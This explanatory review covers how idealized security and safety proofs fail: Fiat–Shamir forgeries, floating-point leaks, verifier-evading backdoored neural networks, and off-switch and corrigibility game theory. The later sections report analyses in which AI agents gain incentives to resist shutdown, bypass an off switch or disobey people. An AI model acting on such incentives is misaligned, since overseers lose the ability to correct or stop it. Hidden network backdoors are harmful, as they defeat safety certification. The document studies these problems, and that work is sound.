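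In step 3 the verifier treats the output as a polynomial. If the output is two numbers, the polynomial is the straight line through the first number at X = 0 and the second at X = 1. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so if the prover has lied about the output, the true line and the claimed line will almost certainly differ at a random r, which allows later steps of the protocol to detect the lie.

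The protocol is sound with a live verifier and a secure commitment scheme. Designers remove the live verifier by computing r as a hash of the digest, the claimed output and the commitment. The resulting protocol is still sound if the hash function is a random oracle.

### A circuit that computes its own challenge

To cheat, a prover needs a circuit whose true output line meets the claimed line exactly at the challenge point. Writing the challenge into the circuit does not work. It changes the circuit, which changes the digest, which changes the challenge. Khovratovich and colleagues avoid this circle by giving the digest to the circuit as its witness. Their circuit does the following:

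1. It reads its witness w as the digest of some circuit.
2. It computes the commitment to w.
3. It hashes w, the claimed output (0, 0) and the commitment, and calls the result c.
4. It outputs (c, c − 1).

The two outputs always differ by one, so no witness can make both zero. The prover nevertheless claims that some witness gives (0, 0). It finishes the circuit, computes the digest, and uses that digest as w. The circuit then hashes exactly what the verifier will hash, so c is the verifier's challenge.

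Suppose the field has 97 elements and c = 23. The circuit outputs 23 and 22, which define the line 23 − X. The claimed outputs, 0 and 0, define a line that is zero everywhere. The verifier compares the two lines at the challenge point, 23, where both are zero, so the check passes. A truly random challenge would equal 23 with probability 1 in 97, and in a field with 2¹²⁸ elements the chance of such a match would be negligible.

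The circuit's output line does have the value zero at the point 23, so the prover can complete the remaining steps honestly, and the verifier accepts every time.

This attack requires a proof system that allows circuits deep enough to compute the commitment and then the hash, plus a few more layers. The prover must also know the hash function and the commitment scheme's settings, both normally public, before choosing the circuit. So for any given hash function, the system is unsound once it accepts deep enough circuits.

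Arnon and Yogev explain why the random oracle proof does not rule this out. The proof fixes an interactive protocol before introducing the oracle that will supply the challenges. The circuit is part of the protocol, so it has no access to the oracle. But anyone can build a real hash function into a circuit.

In a recursive proof, the circuit checks another Fiat–Shamir proof, so it must compute the hash function that produced that proof's challenges. Green points out on Cryptography Engineering that a random oracle has no compact description to put in a circuit, so such proofs cannot exist in the random oracle model. Designers who use recursive proofs therefore give up the model's guarantee.

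### Adding a false proof to an ordinary program

The circuit above does nothing useful, so a cautious user could refuse to accept proofs about it. The second theorem of Khovratovich and colleagues shows that this precaution gives limited protection. Given almost any circuit C, an input and a false output y*, their method produces a new circuit that computes exactly the same function as C, and an accepted proof that the new circuit outputs y*. The theorem applies to what they call admissible circuits, whose witness is at least as long as the digest.

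The rewritten circuit ends with a switch, which combines four numbers into one:

switch(a, b, p, q) = (a − b)(p − q) + q

The function switch(a, b, p, q) returns q if a and b are equal, and p if a is larger than b by one. The new circuit first computes the true output y as before. It then computes a number c and ends with switch(c, c − 1, y, y*). Since c is always one larger than c − 1, the result is always y, and the circuit's function is unchanged.

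The cheating prover pretends that the first two numbers are both 0, which would make the result y*. Suppose the circuit grades homework, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the student's answers are wrong but the prover wants y* = 1. If c = 23, the switch actually gives (23 − 22)(0 − 1) + 1 = 0. With the pretended zeros, it gives (0 − 0)(0 − 1) + 1 = 1. To find the right c, the circuit simulates the switch's part of the proof and calculates where the verifier will test those numbers. At that point the pair (c, c − 1) looks the same as (0, 0), just as in the simpler attack.

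Knowing what the circuit computes therefore does not tell a user whether the proof is trustworthy. The grading circuit gives every student the right grade when run, yet it comes with a proof that wrong answers are right. The problem is visible only in how the circuit is written, which may be hard to inspect if someone has deliberately scrambled a large circuit.

Banning circuits that contain the hash function would not prevent the attack either. Khovratovich and colleagues describe a universal circuit, which runs whatever program it receives as part of its witness. The attacker can supply the hash function in that program, even if the circuit's designer had no particular hash function in mind. This version of the attack needs a very deep circuit. A more practical version works with commitment schemes in which adding the commitments to two pieces of data gives the commitment to both together.

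Some uses of GKR seem safe. Designers sometimes use the protocol only to check a very simple calculation, such as the product of a long list of numbers. The circuit for that calculation has one standard form, so an attacker cannot hide anything in it.

### Repairs

Polyhedra, a company whose proof system Expander is based on GKR, learned of the attack in late January 2025, when its discoverers were about to publish. It quickly released a patch along the lines they suggested, which aim to make the hash function too complex for the circuit to compute. For example, designers can choose a hash function with more layers, or keep the circuits shallow by making the prover commit to some intermediate results. Khovratovich and colleagues know of no attack on a system with these changes, but they describe its security as an open question.

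Arnon and Yogev consider this approach highly impractical. The verifier also has to compute the hash function, so if the function is more complex than the circuit, checking the proof takes more work than running the circuit, when such proofs are meant to make checking take less. Arnon and Yogev also note that the hash function would have to be hard to compute on every input a cheating prover could arrange, which is a stronger requirement than being hard in general.

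Arnon and Yogev's alternative forces the prover to solve a puzzle before it can learn the challenge. The prover hashes its commitment to get the puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the commitment and the solution together to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more steps than the circuit contains, but checking a solution is quick. A malicious circuit could still compute the puzzle, but it would be too small to solve it. The prover cannot give the circuit the solution as an input, because the prover has to commit to the inputs before it can see the puzzle. Arnon and Yogev designed the puzzle to be almost impossible to solve without doing at least a quarter of the work, whereas a single lucky guess can solve a puzzle of the kind Bitcoin uses.

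Arnon and Yogev proved their version of the Fiat–Shamir transform secure in a modified random oracle model, in which the circuit can also query the oracle. The ordinary transform fails in this model, so the model covers the kind of attack that the original one did not. The theorem does not quite cover GKR, because it is for protocols with three messages and GKR has many more. GKR also needs a short description of the circuit, which cannot exist if the circuit contains a random oracle. For GKR, the theorem is therefore evidence that known attacks will fail, not a guarantee. Arnon and Yogev also identify contrived protocols for which their version is still unsound.

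### Statements that a program generates

Khovratovich and colleagues thought their attack was easier because a GKR prover commits to the circuit's input but not to the intermediate steps of the computation, including those that compute the hash. Other proof systems require a commitment to those steps, which left some hope that only GKR was vulnerable.

Fenzi (2026) extended the attack to a different class of protocols in *How to prove more false statements*. Many modern systems receive a program, and running or compiling it produces the statement to be proved, often as a long list of equations in a format called R1CS. If the system derives its first challenge from the program, and the process that turns programs into statements is expressive enough, an attacker who controls the program can make it generate a statement that fits a proof prepared beforehand. Fenzi showed that variants of two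 well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable.

The remedy is to derive the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program. Fenzi proves that the system is then as sound as the underlying protocol is for statements that no program generated. This prevents cheating through the program, but Fenzi's result does not establish that the underlying protocol is sound.

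### Coding slips

Programmers also break Fiat–Shamir proofs by accident, usually by leaving something out of the hash. Cryptographers call the mistake *weak* Fiat–Shamir when the missing part belongs to the statement being proved. Suppose a verifier's last check is that 3x + c = 50, where x is part of the statement and c is the challenge. If x is hashed to produce c, the prover has to choose x before learning c, and so can't pick x to fit the equation. But if the programmer forgot to hash x, the prover can compute c first, say 23, and then pass the check by choosing x = 9.

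*Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security firm OtterSec, reports errors of this kind in six proof systems. In several of them, forging a proof only requires solving a few linear equations. OtterSec demonstrated the danger by inviting readers to use two of the flaws to "prove" that they had a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. One of the six systems was Expander, whose code never hashed the public input. Polyhedra fixed this on 21 January 2026, about a year after patching Expander against the GKR attack.

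One of the two faults in Expander arose because the code departed from the design, and a line or two of extra code fixed it. The other, the 2025 attack, works on *strong* Fiat–Shamir, in which the hash includes the full statement and a description of the circuit. Code that follows this design perfectly is still vulnerable, so an audit that compares the code with the design will not find the problem.

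Leaving the prover's messages out of the hash can be as bad as leaving out the statement. In *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov describe a verifier that hashed the whole statement but computed its final challenge without two of the prover's messages. A cheating prover could learn the challenge first, then solve two equations for the missing messages. An audit found the flaw in September 2023, before the verifier's release, and its maintainers fixed it the next month. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* reports that in June 2025 a security firm found a flaw in a Solana blockchain program that would have let an attacker create tokens from nothing. Solana's developers disabled the program, and nobody found evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

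OtterSec traces the mistakes partly to the way researchers publish. Papers usually describe and analyse the interactive protocol, in which the prover sends each message before the verifier chooses a challenge, and often leave programmers to work out what the hash must include. Large systems also have several layers of code, and the people who write one layer may assume that another handles the hashing. Ordinary tests rarely catch the mistake because they run an honest prover.

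### How much the attack matters in practice

Cryptographers have largely accepted the 2025 result but disagree about what it endangers. The security expert Bruce Schneier sees no way to turn it into a practical attack. His *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025) notes that dozens of papers had already found odd circumstances in which the transform is insecure, and calls the new ones "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)". Khovratovich and colleagues consider the oddness of their first circuit irrelevant, because a proof system is supposed to be sound for every circuit that people use it on. They regard their counterexample as a violation of that basic requirement. They also point out that circuits which compute the hash function and the commitment are common in recursive proofs.

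Part of the disagreement comes from the word "contrived". The older counterexamples required the protocol's designer to include an absurd rule, which no designer would do. The 2025 attack works on an ordinary protocol and needs only a strange circuit, and the person who writes the circuit may be the attacker. The danger to a system therefore depends on who can choose or alter its circuits.

Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, doubts that a real application would end up with a malicious circuit, because other programs for the same task would probably be more efficient. He told Quanta Magazine that he worries more about coding mistakes in the near term, but that he would not sleep well until researchers understood the danger better. Canetti is more alarmed, because programmers often adapt code to run on different systems,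 and an attacker might slip the malicious part into complex code without anyone noticing. Eylon Yogev believes that thieves could easily use the attack to steal money.

In *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Gjøsteen (2025) considers the hopeful view that things are more or less fine as long as people choose their circuits independently of the hash function. He is not sure this is right, and he doubts that anyone could count on people choosing circuits that way. He implies that some people in the blockchain business lack expertise or are dishonest.

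In *Cryptanalysis of Poseidon-Based Fiat-Shamir Protocols*, Hovhannisyan, Asaturyan and Hovhannisyan (2026) also assessed the practical danger, by trying to forge proofs in realistic systems that use Poseidon, the hash function in the Ethereum Foundation's bounty. They wrote the verifier's checks and the calculation of the challenge as a single system of polynomial equations, whose solution would be a forged proof, and tried to solve it with Gröbner bases, a standard algebraic method. They obtained no meaningful forgeries, even after heavily weakening Poseidon.

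This is mildly reassuring about Poseidon but has little bearing on the GKR attack. Hovhannisyan and colleagues were trying to work backwards from a chosen challenge to an input that would produce it, which a good hash function is supposed to prevent. The malicious GKR circuit only computes the hash function forwards, as every honest user does, so it would work just as well with a hash function that has no weakness.

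The older uses of the transform, such as signature schemes, are not in dispute, and Gjøsteen says the attack has no bearing on them. A signature scheme proves one fixed kind of statement, such as that the signer knows a particular secret key, so an attacker has no circuit to choose. For proof systems that accept general programs, even Schneier thinks the theoretical loss is real, because the result rules out general proofs that the transform is secure. Strictly, the 2003 counterexample had already ruled out a proof covering every sound protocol, but cryptographers could still hope for a theorem covering every protocol not designed to fail, and GKR is such a protocol.

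## Verified programs and neural networks that fail on real machines

Random oracles idealize one part of a system, but many proofs also idealize the computer that runs it and the software around it. They assume that arithmetic is exact, memory is unlimited or messages always arrive. If such an assumption is false, a program can do what its theorem rules out, even if the proof is correct and the programmers followed the design.

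### Rounding errors that reveal private data

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. A machine that keeps three digits calculates 1,000 + 1 as 1,000, so 1,000 + 1 − 1,000 comes to 0. If it subtracts first, 1,000 − 1,000 + 1 comes to 1. The common 64-bit format keeps about 16 digits, and the same thing happens with 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) in place of 1,000.

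Even errors this small have undermined differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a database while hiding whether any given person is in it. The publisher adds random noise to each answer. A system is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data never makes any set of answers more than e^ε times as likely. For small ε, this factor is about 1 + ε.

The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability density of noise x is proportional to e^(−|x|/λ). Suppose a database contains 101 people with some disease, or 100 if one particular patient is left out. The distances from any published answer to these two counts differ by at most 1, so the answer's densities in the two cases differ by a factor of at most e^(1/λ). If λ is a million, the noise averages a million in size, and no answer is more than about 1.000001 times as likely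 with the patient as without.

This proof assumes that the noise can take any real value. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that noise generated on a real computer cannot, and that the missing values can reveal private data. Programs typically generate Laplace noise by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and multiplying its logarithm by λ. The random number comes from a finite list of evenly spaced numbers, but their logarithms are unevenly spaced. After rounding, some floating-point numbers are produced more than once and others never. Adding the noise to a count of 100 or 101 therefore gives two sets of possible answers with gaps in different places, and an answer that appears in only one set reveals the true count.

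Larger noise does not help. With the noise scale λ at a million, a single answer still had an almost 40% chance of ruling out one of the two databases. Mironov compares the problem to noise that is always an even number, which would let anyone tell a count of 100 from a count of 101 by checking whether the published answer was odd, however large the noise.

All four general-purpose privacy systems publicly available in 2012 had this flaw. In a test on one of them, PINQ, Mironov recovered an entire database of 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries. According to the theorem, those queries together should have changed the odds that any one person was in the database by no more than about one part in a million.

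Two natural repairs fail. The first is to round the noise to multiples of 2⁻³². This closes the gaps if the true answers are 0 and 1, but if the true answers for two databases differ by 2⁻³³, the databases have no possible published answers in common. The second is to let the noise be any floating-point number. Floating-point numbers lie closer together near zero, so adding noise to 0 can produce finely spaced values between 0 and ½ that adding noise to 1 cannot.

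Mironov's solution adds the noise first and then rounds the total to a multiple of the smallest power of two that is at least λ, so the possible answers are the same for every database. It also cuts off answers larger than some limit B. Mironov proved that this method is private in floating-point arithmetic, provided that the basic operations and the logarithm are rounded correctly. The method increases ε slightly, from 1/λ to 1/λ + 2⁻⁴⁹B/λ. If λ is 100 and B is a million, ε rises from 0.01 by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The repair was possible because a published standard specifies how computers must round, so a theorem can take the rounding into account, whereas nothing comparable can replace a random oracle in every scheme.

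The new theorem still assumes that one person can change the true answer by at most 1, and rounding can make this false as well. Mironov describes a sum that starts at 2³⁰ and subtracts 2⁻²³ about a billion times, giving 2³⁰ − 128. If one person's data raises the starting value by 1, rounding cancels each subtraction, and the result is 2³⁰ + 1. The sum has changed by 129, so noise meant to hide a change of 1 is far too small.

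*Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar attack on Gaussian noise, another common choice, that succeeded even against deep learning models trained with differential privacy. According to a list in a talk by Desfontaines (2023), OpenDP's developers had fixed the problem, Diffprivlib included Mironov's method for Laplace noise but had no fix for other kinds, and SmartNoise Core would stay vulnerable because its developers had retired the project.

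### Neural networks that change with the hardware

A small change to an image, even an invisible one, can make a neural network mislabel it. Verifiers are programs that try to prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Many verifiers replace each pixel's value with the range of values it might take, then calculate the range of outputs that each layer could produce. If the correct label has the highest score throughout the final range, no change below that size can alter the label.

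Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that many verifiers modelled floating-point arithmetic inaccurately and that an attacker could exploit this. They found inputs that disproved a verifier's claims about an already trained network. They also constructed networks that caused another verifier to produce wrong results.

More careful verifiers widen their ranges to allow for rounding in their own calculations, so they correctly bound the output that the network would give in exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these bounds may not hold for the deployed network, which runs in floating-point arithmetic. Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic would have this problem, because it would still be checking the exact-arithmetic version of the network.

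A network adds long lists of numbers, and the order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can also vary from run to run. Szász and colleagues used a sum of 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. Added from left to right, every step is exact and the total is 512, so a verifier that follows this order gives 512 as the only possible result. If a computer instead starts with 2⁵³, adds the ones and then adds −2⁵³, it loses every 1 to rounding and gets 0.

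Szász and colleagues planted sums of this kind in a network that reads handwritten digits. Each sum controlled a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that made the network mislabel images when the sum differed from its usual value. One version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. With the graphics processor and software unchanged, another version labelled 0.11% correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

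Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers. All eight missed a backdoor that depended on the number of bits. Of three backdoors that depended on the order of addition, all eight verifiers caught the easiest, four caught the middle one, and none caught the hardest. The researchers attribute the four detections to luck, because they had proved that the verifiers' methods could not guarantee catching that backdoor.

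These networks were designed to deceive verifiers, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary certified network would fail. Szász and colleagues found that the hardest backdoor switched on in none of the eight environments they tried. But people who receive a network from a stranger need a certificate that holds even if the stranger has tampered with the network. Szász and colleagues also cite other researchers' work in which reordering the additions was enough to create inputs that fool a network.

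The interval method becomes sound if the verifier follows the exact order of operations and rounding rules of the machine that will run the network. If that machine does not always add in the same order, the verifier has to find the worst order. Szász and colleagues suspect that this is computationally intractable in general, and they proved that simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find it. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps rounding errors within known limits, is another possibility. Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier. A certificate from the repaired interval method would apply to a network on a particular kind of machine, and a change of graphics card or software library could invalidate it.

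### Bugs around verified software

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies have to stay consistent even if some computers crash or messages go missing. This is hard to get right, so researchers have built distributed systems with computer-checked proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three of these systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

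Eleven of the bugs were in or around the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications, which formally state what the proofs were supposed to establish. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although their search lasted more than eight months and specifically included them.

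The shim layer bugs came from false assumptions about the program's surroundings. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment destroyed data. In another case, a function from verified code crashed Verdi's main server when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because it ran out of a kind of memory that the proof did not account for.

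The other five bugs affected what the proofs meant. Two of the bugs in the tools could lead them to accept incorrect programs. One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, a feature that most applications rely on. IronFleet had this feature, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include the feature.

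The study is good evidence that verification worked where developers applied it. When Fonseca and colleagues analysed known bugs in mature unverified systems, they found many in the protocols. But they studied only three verified systems, all research prototypes, and concentrated on the source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere. The components where they found bugs are typically a few hundred lines long, which makes testing them practical. The team built tools that, among other things, duplicate and reorder messages and simulate disk errors, and these tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

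### Guaranteed safe AI

The surroundings of a distributed system are mostly networks and disks, whose behaviour engineers can document. Some researchers want similar proofs for AI systems whose surroundings include people, economies and living cells. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a family of such proposals. Their 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. The proposals have three components:

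- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers, and the specification would include rules against collisions. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs before they take effect.

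Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee as conditional on the world model. The model must include every future effect that matters to the specification, or overestimate the range of possible effects. The specification must also capture what people mean by harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how an unreliable model weakens a safety proof. If the verifier has proved that a system is safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system should be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world and hold in the situations the AI system itself brings about. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure of harm that works in normal situations may fail once a capable system optimizes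 for it. A world model could have the same weakness if the system's plans lead into situations the model describes badly.

Andrew Dickson, one of the main critics of the approach, argues that nobody can build adequate models for the most serious threats. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, an AI system that verifies whether the risk of harm from a given DNA sequence is below some limit. Dickson thinks this would require simulating a virus in a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state. In 2024 researchers at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

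Dickson also points out that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine is the one described in the proof. Engineers formally verified the logic of the design for the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying the proposal asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

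Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann argues that a world model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, if the specification requires a temperature to stay below 60 degrees, a model can be sufficient if it establishes that the temperature will stay below 50, even if it doesn't predict the value. However, a more cautious model supports fewer conclusions, and one that allows any temperature up to 500 degrees could not show that this specification is met.

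This trade-off is probably hardest to manage where people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both understandable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing ways each person might behave and proving the system safe for all of them. The proof may miss what people really do if the list is too short, but hardly any advice could be proved safe if the list includes everything a person could conceivably do in response. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could construct a cautious but useful model of human psychology, and the defenders seem to have answered this objection least well.

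Some of the other replies make the task easier by narrowing the claim. Martinez Suñe objects to Dickson's suggestion that the proponents promise a failure rate of zero, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, says that for DNA, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would establish only that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. He says the plan was never to have a machine work out which sequences are safe. This is far more feasible, but it relies on the board to judge which sequences are safe and is more modest than the DNA application that Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

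Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false. Some relevant facts may not exist yet. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction.

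To deal with such surprises, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system while it runs. If events contradict the world model, a simpler backup system would take over and bring things to a safe state. They also suggest limiting how long a system may run before it must be verified again. One critic, who had attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but it is less convincing as an objection to the design, because a conditional proof is more useful if something checks its conditions, as the tools of Fonseca and colleagues do for distributed systems.

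The same critic called the whole programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. In early 2025 a defender conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but said that the proposal was less than a year old and that ARIA, a British government research agency, was funding projects that should test it. Ammann pointed to aviation, railways and self-driving cars as areas where the approach was already useful or soon would be. Omohundro expected AI systems to make formal proofs easy to produce and widely available. AI systems have since produced computer-checked proofs of major results, which makes the verifier look much more achievable than it did in 2024. Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help with proofs. His doubts concern the world model, which also requires measurements of cells, bodies and people that a better theorem prover cannot supply.

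## Safety arguments that assume a perfectly rational agent

Guaranteed safe AI treats the AI system as a black box and idealizes its surroundings, but other alignment arguments idealize the system itself. They assume an agent that assigns a probability to everything relevant, updates these probabilities correctly and always takes the action with the highest expected value. Some researchers hope that studying such an agent will show them how to achieve corrigibility, meaning that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it.

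### The off-switch game

A rational agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Russell and three co-authors looked for conditions under which this reason disappears (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*). In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot's goal is to achieve as much value for the human as possible, and it has three options:

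1. Act without permission, which yields U.
2. Switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. Defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. Deferring to a perfectly rational human is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm, so the robot has no reason to disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to such a human is never worse than acting immediately or switching itself off, whatever the robot's probabilities are, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

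The robot defers because the human's decision carries information about U. If a random event such as lightning pressed the switch half the time, deferring would be worth only 2.

People fall between the flawless human and the lightning. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e. This exceeds 4, the value of acting without deferring, only when e is below 0.3. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, it defers only when e is below 1 − p, the probability it assigns to being wrong itself. A robot that is 99% sure defers only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time. If the robot is certain, any chance of human error removes its incentive to defer.

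The robot's incentive to defer to people therefore shrinks as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that has learned all it expects to learn from people has no further use for their corrections, even if it has learned the wrong thing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not hide this dependence. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also analysed a human who errs mostly when little is at stake and allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, this human wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 12% of the time and an action worth 1 about 45% of the time. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance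 σ², its incentive to defer is

σ² × (how strongly the human's decision responds to U) − |μ| × (the probability of a correction).

A designer could strengthen the incentive by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations, however, this reduced the robot's value to the human, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Learning what a person wants

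The off-switch game is a small case of a broader model that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues had set out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals by assuming the person pursues them efficiently. In the cooperative version, a human and a robot play a game with a shared reward that depends on a parameter θ, which only the human sees. Both players know the prior probability of each value of θ, and each sees the other's actions.

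In one of their examples, the human makes two items of office supplies, and then the robot makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumed she was ignoring it would learn only that she prefers paperclips. If all values of θ were equally likely at the start, its best choice would then be 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. But if she gives up 0.04 by making one of each, and the robot understands that she is teaching it, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, or 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

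The example shows why the researchers wanted a cooperative model, but also how much the players must already share. The best pair of strategies shows what the human and robot could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would have to cope with failures of coordination. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) is mainly about lower bounds on the resources alignment requires, but it also criticizes the assumption that both players start with the same probabilities.

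*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises the more basic objection that the model leaves out the problem of how people could communicate what they value. In the model, an efficient solution might be for the human to send θ to the robot, after which both would know the reward, but real people cannot write down everything they value.

According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), there can be a limit to how much a robot learns about a human's goal from efficient behaviour, even when the human is almost perfectly rational. Suppose only one action is best for the human's true goal, while that action and one other tie for best under a different goal. If the robot initially considers the two goals equally likely and the human picks evenly among the best actions, seeing the shared action raises the robot's probability for the true goal to 2/3. Making the human more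 rational does not raise it further.

Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve such games that also works for some humans who are not fully rational. The robot still needs a correct description of how the human behaves.

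### Humans who know less than the robot

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational, and shows that the robot may then do better by bypassing the switch.

In their example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and the assistant knows which of two kinds of code it has. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

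| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average result is 1. The assistant can raise the average to 7/4 by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The person benefits too, because the two players share a goal. But the assistant no longer always defers to the person, and that constant deference is what made the original theorem attractive.

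Garber and colleagues proved that some changes that might be expected to make the assistant defer more can make it defer less. These include giving the person more information, giving the assistant less, and letting the two exchange short messages. Deferring is always among the best policies if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, but this is least likely to be true of very capable systems, where shutdown matters most.

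The game also assumes that asking does not reduce the payoff. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, a flawless human's advice improves the result from 4 to 7, so the robot would act without permission if asking reduced the payoff by more than 3. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions the assumptions about learning, arguing that an AI agent might not value learning and, even if it did, might not learn people's actual preferences. The first possibility matters because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof closely resembles a standard theorem that free information never makes a rational agent worse off in expectation.

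Some of the original result still holds under these changes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other kinds of belief and human error, and confirms that a robot certain of the action's value has an incentive to defer only if the human is rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference to an imperfect human under several models of human error. These results support building AI systems that represent their uncertainty, but uncertainty alone does not guarantee that a system will defer.

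### Robots with the wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a human's preferences from the human's orders and decides each time whether to obey. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. With a human who isn't perfectly rational, this robot sometimes disobeys, and the human is better off as a result.

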